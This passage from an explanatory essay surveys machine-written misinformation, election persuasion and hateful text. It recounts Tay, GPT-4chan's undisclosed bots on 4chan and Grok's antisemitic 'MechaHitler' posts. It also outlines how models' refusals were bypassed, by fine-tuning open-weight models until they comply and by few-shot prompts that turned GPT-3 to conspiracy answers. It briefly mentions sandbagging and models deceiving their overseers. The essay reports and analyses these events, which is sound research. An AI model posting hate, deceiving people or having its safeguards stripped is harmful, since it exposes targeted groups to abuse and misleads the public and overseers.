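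In one campaign that Tadepalli cites, only 1.7% of the voters contacted answered the chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in touch for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters contacted, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. Even if every reply had led to a conversation, and one conversation in 25 had won a vote, the campaign would have gained 68 votes, or 0.07% of those contacted. That could decide a very close race, but an ordinary volunteer operation could hope to gain as many.

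Voters did not often use chatbots for election news. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026), Leticia Bode and Katie Groome's account of a researchers' meeting held a few days before the vote, cites a survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. Most political questions to chatbots were requests for facts. In one researcher's tests, chatbots were right 92% to 95% of the time about when, where and how to vote, and less often in Spanish. Wrong answers to such questions could cause some people to lose their vote, even if no one meant to mislead them.

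False claims of election fraud still spread widely. Jared Holt, who monitored social media for the research company Open Measures, wrote in *After the Vote* that thousands of accounts promoted reports of power cuts and faulty machines as deliberate sabotage. The rumours declined considerably after President Trump said he was willing to accept the results. Holt did not attribute the rumours to AI. The episode suggests that one prominent person's position mattered more than the number of posts people could produce, although the Republicans' clear defeat may also have discouraged the rumours.

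### How small an effect researchers could have found

Political persuasion usually has small effects, which are hard to measure. A review of 59 experiments on American campaign advertisements found an average effect on vote choice of 0.7 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this review as a benchmark.

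Suppose researchers show machine-written posts to one group of voters and not to another, and that voters are evenly divided between two candidates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change, using the usual statistical standard, they need about

n = 4 / d²

people in each group, where d is the change in vote share, written as a decimal.

| Change in vote share | People needed in each group |
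|---|---|
| 4 points | 2,500 |
| 1 point | 40,000 |
| 0.7 points | 80,000 |
| 0.1 points | 4,000,000 |

Researchers need fewer participants if they ask about voting intentions beforehand. But almost no experiment can detect an effect of a tenth of a percentage point, even though an effect that small is enough to decide some elections.

The evidence from real elections is much less sensitive, because there is no comparison group. Collections of deepfakes count examples but don't measure their effect on voters. Comparing results with polls can only reveal an effect larger than the usual polling error, which was about four points in the key races of 2026. This comparison would probably have exposed a bot campaign that moved 5% of voters, but would have missed one that moved 1%.

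The low response rates are a better reason to doubt that such a campaign happened. An operator whose posts change the mind of one reader in 100 would have to reach practically every voter to move 1% of them. Apart from Romania, where the evidence concerns TikTok videos, none of the exposed operations appears to have come close to that reach.

Campaigns could produce much better evidence. They already choose which voters to text, so they could leave out a random selection and compare the two groups. American states record who voted, so a campaign could measure the effect on turnout without surveying voters. Operators of covert networks could run the same test, but they are unlikely to publish the results.

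## Hateful and extremist posts written by machines

In 2019, OpenAI listed abusive social media posts among the uses of language models it feared. Such posts can do harm without changing anyone's vote. A hateful post might draw a reader into an extremist movement, drive its target offline, or make other users more willing to write similar posts. Language models have made hateful text very easy to produce, but there is much less evidence that machine-written hate has recruited or silenced anyone, or changed how people talk.

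### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot designed to write like a 19-year-old American girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Trolls taught it to post racist and sexist messages. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours, by which time it had tweeted more than 96,000 times.

Users wrote many of the offensive tweets themselves, because Tay would repeat a phrase if told to. But Tay also denied the Holocaust in answer to a plain question. Microsoft had expected some trouble and had given Tay canned answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014.

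Tay is fairly weak evidence for the fear about GPT-2. Trolls had to write much of the abuse themselves, and they depended on an account that Microsoft could switch off. Someone with their own language model would not need a crowd of helpers or Microsoft's account.

### Extremist versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, of the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, tested whether extremists could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda. Solaiman and colleagues published the results in OpenAI's November 2019 report. The Middlebury researchers thought extremists might use the model to introduce newcomers to an ideology, and to drop very extreme text into ordinary conversations as a signal to existing members. They also thought the quality of the text might not matter much. Extremists already tried to swamp discussions on YouTube and Reddit, and for that purpose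 a comment only had to roughly fit the post above it.

They fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, each on a different body of writing:

| Ideology | Training texts |
|---|---|
| White supremacism | Manifestos by five far-right attackers |
| Jihadist Islamism | Speeches by Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of the Islamic State, in English translation |
| Anarchism | 22 issues of the magazine *Green Anarchy* and a book |
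| Marxism-Leninism | Works by Lenin, Mao and Muammar Gaddafi, and a treatise from Peru's Shining Path |

Each model completed a neutral sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. The researchers then used the last sentence of its output as the next prompt, and repeated this until they had four passages, which they joined into one text. They made about 50 of these texts with each model.

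There is no accepted way to score a text's ideology, so the researchers looked for indirect signs. They listed the ten most distinctive words in each model's output and used software to sort the texts into four groups by topic. The words matched the ideologies, and the groups mostly did too, although a second sorting method did not produce a clear right-wing group. One text from the white supremacist model attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to the usual targets, apparently because one of the manifestos sets out its opponents' arguments to rebut them.

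These tests measure vocabulary and subject matter, so a text can pass them without making sense. The jihadist sample in the report has the right religious terms but is barely coherent. The researchers had not yet shown any of the texts to readers.

In a small test, Grover's detector recognised far less of the machine-written extremist text than of ordinary GPT-2 text, but it still labelled human writing correctly almost every time. The researchers concluded that catching machine-written extremist text in real time was unrealistic. Detectors have since improved, and by 2026 it was probably realistic to catch a manifesto this way, though it may still be unrealistic for a one-line comment.

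*The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) found that GPT-3 made it much easier to generate extremist text. Fine-tuning GPT-2 had taken 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer. Its output always sounded like a manifesto, and a model fine-tuned on white supremacist text could not easily switch to jihadist text. GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the prompt.

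When first asked about QAnon, GPT-3 gave neutral and mostly accurate answers, including that there was no evidence that the anonymous figure behind QAnon worked in military intelligence. The researchers then added three example questions to the prompt, with answers written from a believer's point of view. After that, GPT-3 answered that the figure was a real insider, and its answers also reflected a believer's outlook on subjects the examples had not mentioned, such as vaccines.

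GPT-3 could also imitate whole threads from Iron March, a defunct neo-Nazi forum, with several invented members encouraging one another. McGuffie and Newhouse took all their examples from the first or second attempt rather than picking the best of many.

McGuffie and Newhouse's most important result was probably the invented threads. People who join extremist movements are often looking for a group to belong to, and a forum full of invented members could make a tiny movement look large. But McGuffie and Newhouse based their argument on what GPT-3 could write and didn't measure its effect on anyone. They acknowledged that most research on online radicalisation consisted of case studies. They also thought extremists might be too suspicious of strangers for synthetic text to work well on them.

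McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's own safeguards strong. They worried more that somebody would release a similar model without any.

### Toxic text from harmless prompts

Language models could also produce abuse when nobody wanted it. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had five language models complete the first half 25 times. They scored the results with Perspective, a program that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion, and counted text that scored above 50% as toxic.

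Given a harmless prompt, GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation half the time, and the smallest GPT-2 did so 48% of the time. Given a toxic prompt, the rates were 87% for GPT-3 and 88% for that GPT-2. All five models also produced toxic text within 100 attempts when given no prompt.

"Half the time" refers to the worst of 25 tries, so it makes toxic output sound more common than it was. If the tries were independent, GPT-2's figure means that at least 2.6% of its continuations were toxic on average. The harmless openings were also not typical, because Gehman and colleagues deliberately chose half of their sentences for being toxic overall. At least a third of the harmless openings therefore came from sentences that turned abusive in the original. Perspective's toxicity scores are also sometimes wrong, and tend to be too high for text that mentions minorities.

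Even so, a rate of a few per cent is too high for a product that answers millions of people. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a later Google model, treats even one toxic suggestion in 100 as a serious problem.

Gehman and colleagues tried several ways to reduce GPT-2's toxic output, but none was reliable. Blocking a list of swear words and slurs reduced the 48% only to 43%, since a sentence can be hateful without containing any of them. Training GPT-2 further on non-toxic text reduced it to 23%. Steering each word with a second program that recognised toxicity gave 17%, but they generated only ten continuations per opening with this method. Each continuation also took 14 seconds instead of a fifth of a second.

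### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, built almost exactly the bot people had feared in 2019. He fine-tuned GPT-J, a free model from the research group EleutherAI, on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan notorious for racism, misogyny and conspiracy theories. He called it GPT-4chan and let it post on /pol/ without telling anyone there.

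Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports that Kilcher's ten bots wrote 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, a tenth of everything on the board. Matching that pace of about 625 posts an hour would have taken 25 to 125 people writing around the clock, at the rates of 5 to 25 posts an hour that Musser found for paid Russian propagandists.

Kilcher had made one bot's connection appear to come from the Seychelles, and users noticed it because it posted in so many threads under that country's flag. Some thought it was a bot, while others suspected a government agent or a team of people, partly because its replies seemed too human.

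The best clue was the bot's many blank replies. People on 4chan sometimes post a picture without text, and the model had learned to leave out the text but could not attach a picture. Kilcher turned this bot off after 48 hours, and The Next Web reported that most users had not realised there were other bots. Users kept accusing one another of being bots for days after he had stopped them all, according to Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic*. The bot's behaviour exposed it more than its writing did, which is consistent with the experience of the large platforms.

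Many researchers were appalled. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, pointed out that no ethics board would have approved an experiment that exposed people to thousands of hateful posts without their consent. Kilcher had also published the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. People downloaded it more than 1,000 times before the company cut off access. Percy Liang of Stanford University wrote a statement condemning the release, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July (Vee 2022, *Automated Trolling*). Liang accepted that there could be good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text, but thought none justified how Kilcher used his.

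Kilcher called the project a prank. According to a report by The Verge, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, he argued that /pol/ users expected both bots and bad language. He asked his critics for a concrete example of harm. Roman Ring, a DeepMind engineer, answered that the bots had reinforced opinions on the board and that it was "not impossible" they had pushed somebody over the edge.

Kilcher was wrong to deceive people whether or not he harmed them. Neither side had evidence about the harm, because nobody compared what users wrote before and after the bots arrived. 4chan was also an unusually easy target. Posters are anonymous and need no followers, so a bot's post gets the same treatment as anyone else's. /pol/ resembled the Idaho Medicaid consultation, where a student's machine-written comments also reached readers automatically. The same ten bots would have started with no audience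 on Facebook.

Kilcher's case strongly supports McGuffie and Newhouse's worry about unregulated models. Kathryn Cramer, a critic whom Vee cites, argued that Kilcher used GPT-J because OpenAI would have banned him for trying this with GPT-3. The training posts were also free to download. Vee doubted that "the AI community" could enforce its standards on people who needed nothing from it.

### Refusal training and open-weight models

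Developers have since trained mainstream chatbots to refuse many hateful requests. They collect many requests, including abusive ones, and have people or other models write or rate answers. They then adjust the chatbot's parameters to make the preferred answers more likely, and the preferred answer to an abusive request is usually a refusal. GPT-2 had no such training, so when The Verge's staff typed in an antisemitic sentence in 2019, it continued the text.

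Refusal training works best when a request is obviously abusive. The Chinese operators behind the 2026 data-centre campaign also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", but OpenAI reported that it refused to write personal attacks on him. The operators behind the tariff campaign, however, got large batches of short Chinese comments from it, some of which promoted the idea that Jewish money manipulates public opinion.

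An open-weight model is harder to protect because its refusals are stored in the same parameters as everything else it has learned. Anyone who downloads it can train it a little more on examples where it complies, until it stops refusing, or fine-tune it on hateful posts, as Kilcher did. Researchers defeated the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’*.

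People can sometimes get hateful or extremist content from a language model without retraining it. In December 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published *The Safety Divide*, a study of how easily people could get such content from open models. The ADL tested 17 of them that September, according to Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025). The researchers scored each model on how often it refused, evaded its own safety rules or gave harmful content. Jewish Insider reported that the models produced Holocaust denial in about 14% of cases.

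The results do not show a neat division between open and closed models, despite the study's title. The Forward gave these scores out of 100:

| Model | Parameters free to download? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | No | 94 |
| Microsoft's Phi-4 | Yes | 84 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | No | 75 |
| Google's Gemma-3 | Yes | 57 |

Phi-4 did better than GPT-5, so an open model can be well behaved as released. Open and closed models differ more after release, because Microsoft cannot monitor or correct a copy of Phi-4 on somebody's own computer. Refusal training therefore makes casual abuse less convenient but does little to stop someone with Kilcher's skills.

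### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025, the social network X's own assistant, Grok, posted hateful material. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which, like X, is owned by Elon Musk. Users can call on it in a public conversation, and it replies publicly. *Asking Grok* (2026) collected a sample of 452,045 of its replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025, so it was writing at least 5,400 a day on average.

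On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic comments and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Some of the Nazi references came in reply to people who had not asked for them, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI said an update the previous night had brought back old instructions to not be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human. Grok tended to add to any hate speech already in a thread.

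This is much the same behaviour that McGuffie and Newhouse had exploited in GPT-3. A language model tends to continue in the manner of the text it receives. Refusal training has to overcome that tendency, which xAI's instructions apparently strengthened.

xAI's first response was to delete posts and start blocking hate speech before Grok could publish it, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported. It also suspended Grok's replies. The faulty update had been running for 16 hours, as long as Tay lasted in 2016. xAI later apologised, removed the old instructions and published the new ones.

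Musk gave two different explanations. On 9 July he said that Grok had followed users' prompts too readily. Three days later, in a post quoted by Maginative, he complained that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through Grok's instructions, but too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. Both explanations could be partly right. The instructions may have removed a limit on what Grok would write, but the model must have learned the material somewhere. Outsiders could read the new instructions but not the training data.

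Nobody in 2019 worried much about this kind of failure. The usual defences against bots are designed to detect suspicious accounts, but Grok posted from an official one. It also had no trouble finding readers, which has been the main obstacle for most influence operations. But xAI could stop the posts by switching off a single account, which nobody can do with an outside network of bots.

Later that year, from August to October, the ADL held more than 25,000 conversations with six chatbots to see how well they recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist ideas. Grok came last with 21 points out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude came first with 80, according to Tom's Guide. The ADL found that the models generally struggled most with extremism.

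A gap this large suggests that a developer's choices matter a great deal. But the test measured how chatbots respond to hateful ideas, not how readily they write hateful posts on request. The score also covers anti-Zionist claims, and people disagree about which of those are hateful. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

### Recruitment, harassment and normalisation

Recruitment has the least evidence behind it. The Middlebury studies show that models can write what a recruiter might want, but not that anyone joined a movement because of it. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that almost a third of chatbot responses in a pilot test gave meaningful help to people preparing terrorist acts, but those people have already decided to act. Experiments in which chatbots changed people's opinions are also weak evidence about recruitment. They dealt mostly with ordinary political questions,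 joining a violent group is a far bigger step than moving ten points on an opinion scale, and most of the effect faded within months.

There is also no shortage of extremist writing, so more manifestos would probably make little difference. Fellow extremists to talk to may be scarcer, and a group with five members could use a language model to look like a group of 500. This seems the most plausible way for machine text to help a recruiter. To show that it happens, researchers would need cases, perhaps from court records or interviews with former members, in which the people who attracted someone to a group turned out not to exist.

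There is better reason to expect harm from harassment, which needs neither good writing nor a large audience. An abusive post that nobody likes or shares can still hurt the person it attacks, so a better measure of harm would be whether targets post less, lock their accounts or leave the platform. Chinese operators have claimed such results against dissidents, but mostly through paid staff and false complaints. There is much stronger evidence of harm from AI-made sexual images than from AI-written text.

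GPT-4chan and Grok are the most relevant cases for judging whether machines make hostile speech seem normal. GPT-4chan wrote a tenth of the posts on /pol/, a busy board, but hostile speech was already normal there, so it is a poor place to look for a change. Grok's posts reached a much more ordinary audience. A hateful reply from an official account might suggest to users that the platform tolerates such language, though the public outcry and xAI's apology might equally have suggested that it does not.

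Researchers could test this with the method used in *Asking Grok*, which matched 169,137 of Grok's replies with the posts that had prompted them. They could apply it to the days around 8 July to see whether people wrote more hostile posts after a hateful reply from Grok than in similar conversations where it had replied normally. But the paper's data end in May, and xAI deleted many of the posts that such a study would need.

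## How laboratories and governments changed their priorities

In 2019 OpenAI held back a model mainly out of concern about false and abusive text. By 2026 such text was one item on longer lists of harms, usually below hacking, biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main safety document, but three months later the European Union told developers to assess manipulation.

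### From GPT-3 to the International AI Safety Report

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3, still discussed misuse before any other harm and listed misinformation first among its examples, ahead of spam and phishing. But the professional threat analysts OpenAI consulted had seen no discernible change since GPT-2 in the operations most likely to benefit from language models. The paper gave more space to bias, such as the words GPT-3 associated with different races and religions.

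"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a March 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, turned attention further away from malicious users. They wrote mainly about harms that would happen even if every user were honest, including the energy and money that large models consume, the prejudices in text taken from the web, and readers mistaking fluent writing for understanding. They discussed deliberate misuse in a short passage that cited McGuffie and Newhouse's work on invented extremist forums.

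In December 2021 researchers at DeepMind sorted the harms of language models into 21 risks under six headings. One of the four risks listed as malicious uses was that the models would make disinformation cheaper to produce. A separate heading, "misinformation harms", covered a model that gives an honest user wrong information, such as bad medical advice. Since then "AI misinformation" has meant both a propagandist's article and a chatbot's mistake. OpenAI had been worried about propaganda, but many later documents and surveys are mostly about chatbots' mistakes.

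OpenAI put GPT-4 on sale in March 2023 and published a long account of its risks, called a system card, the same day. Disinformation was fourth in the card's list of about a dozen risks, after the model's own errors, harmful content and bias. OpenAI's testers thought GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. They rated this ability far higher than anyone had rated GPT-2's, but OpenAI still released the model.

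The public statements of 2023 show the change most clearly. In March an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The first danger it raised was that machines would flood information channels with propaganda. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention misinformation, though it was only one sentence long. In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union declared that they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that advanced AI might amplify risks such as disinformation.

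Companies' promises to address deception mostly left out text. In July 2023 seven American developers agreed with the White House to work on marking AI-made sound and pictures. In February 2024 twenty technology companies signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI audio, video and images in elections. Neither agreement covered machine-written comments or news stories, which OpenAI had warned about.

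The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts with the backing of some 30 governments, still covers the 2019 fear of machine-written misinformation, but as one of several concerns. Its chapter on malicious uses has a section on influence and manipulation alongside others on crime, hacking, and biological and chemical weapons. The experts judged that people were already using AI to manipulate others but that the practice was not yet widespread.

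### Persuasion in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first, tracked four: hacking, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the ability to act autonomously, and persuasion. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of work, and that a model could make any persuasion up to its own level almost free. It set out four levels:

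| Level | What the model's persuasion can match | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible effect, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | An opinion piece from a reputable outlet, or a talk with a typical person | Help for biased journalism, scams and election campaigns, like hiring a large, very cheap workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
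| Critical | Something that could get almost anyone to act against their own interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or below once safeguards were in place. The 2019 fear fits the Medium row almost exactly, since a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce is what the Internet Research Agency had to pay for. So by the end of 2023 OpenAI had already decided that this kind of harm was no reason to withhold a model, although the later removal of persuasion got far more attention.

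OpenAI used the scale in August 2024 to rate GPT-4o, placing it just inside Medium for persuasion. The model's political articles were no more persuasive than human-written ones overall, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons.

The High level was much harder to test. OpenAI did not define "country-wide change agent", and it called its thresholds speculative. The gap between Medium and High was also large. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI could out-argue champion debaters, which is well beyond a typical person's ability, but winning arguments with paid volunteers does not necessarily mean a model can swing an election. If the scale had still been in force in 2026, OpenAI would have had to decide which level this result met.

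It did not have to, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, left persuasion out. The new version tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk must meet five criteria:

1. OpenAI can identify a plausible way for the harm to come about.
2. Tests can measure the relevant ability.
3. The harm is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
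4. Nobody could have caused it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody can undo it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria, and emphasised its definition of severe harm. It did not discuss the other criteria, and persuasion does not clearly fail all of them. For example, governments could hire trolls in 2021, but they could not hold millions of tailored conversations at today's prices. A country can also seldom rerun an election, even if voters later drop a false belief. Severity is the strongest ground for excluding persuasion, because an influence operation kills people only through a long chain of other events.

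The five criteria explain less well why OpenAI did not move persuasion to its new list of research categories. The list covers abilities that do not meet the criteria but that OpenAI still wants to study because they could contribute to severe harm. It includes nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

Parts of the old persuasion category survived elsewhere in OpenAI's framework. In 2023 the category had included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). In 2025 OpenAI placed deception under "Undermining Safeguards", which concerns a model that works against the controls on it, so the focus moved from deceiving the public to deceiving the people in charge of the model. Social engineering appeared as something a model might need to do while carrying out a cyberattack on its own.

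### OpenAI's alternative and the critics' reply

OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), listed three other ways of handling persuasion. The Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, would rule out political manipulation. Usage rules would restrict campaigning and lobbying, and investigators would look for influence operations. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where media came from. C2PA suits pictures and video much better than text pasted into a post.

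Critics objected mainly to the timing and the message. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks less priority just as their models were "inching up" on them. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that detects AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states than to the average user.

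Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, made a different objection. On his reading, OpenAI had left persuasion out because it expected the harms to be ordinary and reversible. He did not believe they would stay that way, because far more capable systems might persuade almost anybody, and perhaps other AIs as well. This concern is closer to the loss of human control than to fake news, and few people had it in 2019.

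An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the decision. The researcher thought usage rules were a reasonable way to deal with propaganda, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer and more ambivalent risk than help with a chemical attack. A persuasive model can promote a conspiracy theory or talk someone out of one.

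The defence is right that a test before release cannot show whether a propagandist will find an audience. OpenAI learned far more about that from the operations it caught. But the experiments with tens of thousands of people showed that persuasion itself can be measured quite well. Nobody has established how many points of change on an opinion scale make a model too dangerous to release. OpenAI could have kept publishing the measurements without settling that question, which would have given outsiders a common scale for comparing its models. The approach it chose instead also depends on seeing what users do, which OpenAI cannot do when someone downloads an open-weight model or uses another company's.

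Anthropic had never included persuasion in its framework. In October 2024 it explained that it was consulting experts but did not think the ability was understood well enough to make firm commitments.

### Harmful manipulation

In the spring of 2025 the European Union seemed to be moving in the same direction as OpenAI. Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried about a draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, which made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final code, published that July, names four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and "harmful manipulation". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply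 with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. It singles out long exchanges in which people do not realise somebody is influencing them. This description fits an AI swarm or a chatbot with a hidden political aim better than spam or an isolated fake article.

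Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations as they converse with it, causing severe harm.

OpenAI also had to address the subject again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the European code and a Californian law. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, and names influence operations and election interference. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for the other three risks and sorts models into three tiers for each, but does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the subject is so new, and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

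OpenAI published a four-level scale for persuasion in 2023, so the subject can hardly have been entirely new to the company in 2026. European law led OpenAI to put the heading back into its documents, but the company has not restored the scale so far.

Outside the laboratories, misinformation remained a leading concern. The World Economic Forum, which asks hundreds of experts and leaders each year to rank global risks, put misinformation and disinformation first for the coming two years in both its 2024 and 2025 reports. In 2026 it came second, behind economic conflict between states. The survey measures respondents' concerns rather than actual damage, and it covers misinformation from every source, including what politicians write themselves.

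The public's worries have also stayed close to those of 2019. In a survey published by the Pew Research Center in April 2025, 66% of American adults said they were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 56% for job losses. Among AI experts, 70% were highly concerned about inaccurate information. The question applies at least as well to chatbots' mistakes as to deliberate disinformation, so the results only partly reflect the fear that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-2.

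### Why priorities changed

The lack of a visible surge in machine-written misinformation explains only part of the change in priorities. By the time OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks, it had exposed a series of influence operations with few readers, and the 2024 elections had passed without a clear case of machine-written text changing a result. This must have made the decision easier. But nobody had carried out a biological attack with a language model's help either, and OpenAI kept biological weapons on the list. Much of the change also came in 2023, before those elections.

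Models' growing skill in biology and hacking explains more of the change. In June 2025 OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High level for biology. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that an upcoming model, Astra, did so well in evaluations that the company could not rule out the Critical level for hacking. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. Safety staff with limited time had good reason to work on these risks first.

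But models were becoming more persuasive over the same period, so growing ability alone does not explain why hacking became a higher priority and misinformation a lower one. Skill at hacking leads to harm more directly than skill at persuasion, because an attacker can use a working exploit at once against any machine with that flaw, while a propagandist with a persuasive article still has to find people who will read it.

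Chatbots also changed where developers looked for harm. GPT-2's output could hurt people only after somebody posted it, whereas ChatGPT talks directly to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom confide in it. A company is also more plainly responsible for what its chatbot tells a troubled user than for what a stranger does with its text elsewhere. DeepMind's researchers had given the harms of conversation their own heading in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. When OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category, it said it would keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effect on emotional well-being. In October 2025, after reports of users in crisis, it added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests.

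The last explanation is American politics. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which wrote the 2023 forecast on influence operations with OpenAI and CSET, had helped track false claims about the 2020 and 2022 elections and had reported some posts to the platforms. Republican politicians and conservative groups saw this as government censorship carried out through universities. A House committee demanded documents, activists sued, and the legal costs ran into millions of dollars. The observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, left in 2023, and Stanford did not renew DiResta's contract in 2024. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said its work on child safety would continue, but the research on elections ended. In June 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a related case against the government because the plaintiffs had not shown that they had a right to sue, without deciding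 whether officials had violated free speech.

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the federal government cut much of its work on misinformation. The Justice Department disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence in February. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, and the National Science Foundation began cancelling research grants on misinformation. In July the administration's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation from the government's main guide to managing AI risk. Britain moved in a similar direction for its own reasons. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

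OpenAI's definition of severe harm is enough to explain the change in its new framework, which it published the day before the State Department closed its office. The timing does not show that OpenAI acted for political reasons. The company continued to expose Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations, and Google DeepMind, which was equally open to political pressure, added manipulation to its own framework that same year.

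Political pressure probably affected the evidence about influence operations more than it affected the laboratories' documents. It removed people whose job was to find these operations and left the public more dependent on reports from AI companies and platforms. The small number of visible incidents is therefore slightly weaker evidence that such operations are rare in 2026 than it would have been in 2022.

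### The case for putting other harms first

People who wanted to move on from the fears of 2019 disagreed about what should replace them. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors thought the most important harms were already happening. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, they replied that the danger came from companies deploying automated systems now, and that talk of powerful future minds distracted from exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power. In their view, warning about what bad people might do with a model also helped the model's maker by making the product sound powerful and shifting the blame to someone else. GPT-2's press coverage gives this argument some support.

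Those who signed the statement on extinction judged risks by whether people could recover from them. A society can find out that it has been lied to, correct the record and vote again, but it cannot recover from extinction and may not be able to regain control of an AI system that has escaped. On this view, even a small chance of such an outcome deserves more attention than a likely but limited harm. The argument depends on that chance being more than negligible, which its critics dispute.

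A third argument, common among people who work on biological weapons and hacking, is that a model matters most when it supplies something attackers lack. Few people know how to make a dangerous virus or break into a well-defended network, so a model that provides this knowledge removes a real obstacle, but propagandists were never short of people who could write. This is a version of the sceptics' argument about supply, and the record of exposed operations supports it quite well.

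One objection to the ranking is that these harms are not separate. A government that wants to regulate AI, or to warn people during an epidemic, needs the public to believe accurate information. On this view, misinformation is a risk that makes the others worse, as the governments at Bletchley also held. But this argument is about all misinformation, and machine-written text is only part of that.

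### Withholding models in 2019 and 2026

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it quoted its charter's prediction that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less in future. It did later publish less, but for different reasons than the ones it gave for GPT-2.

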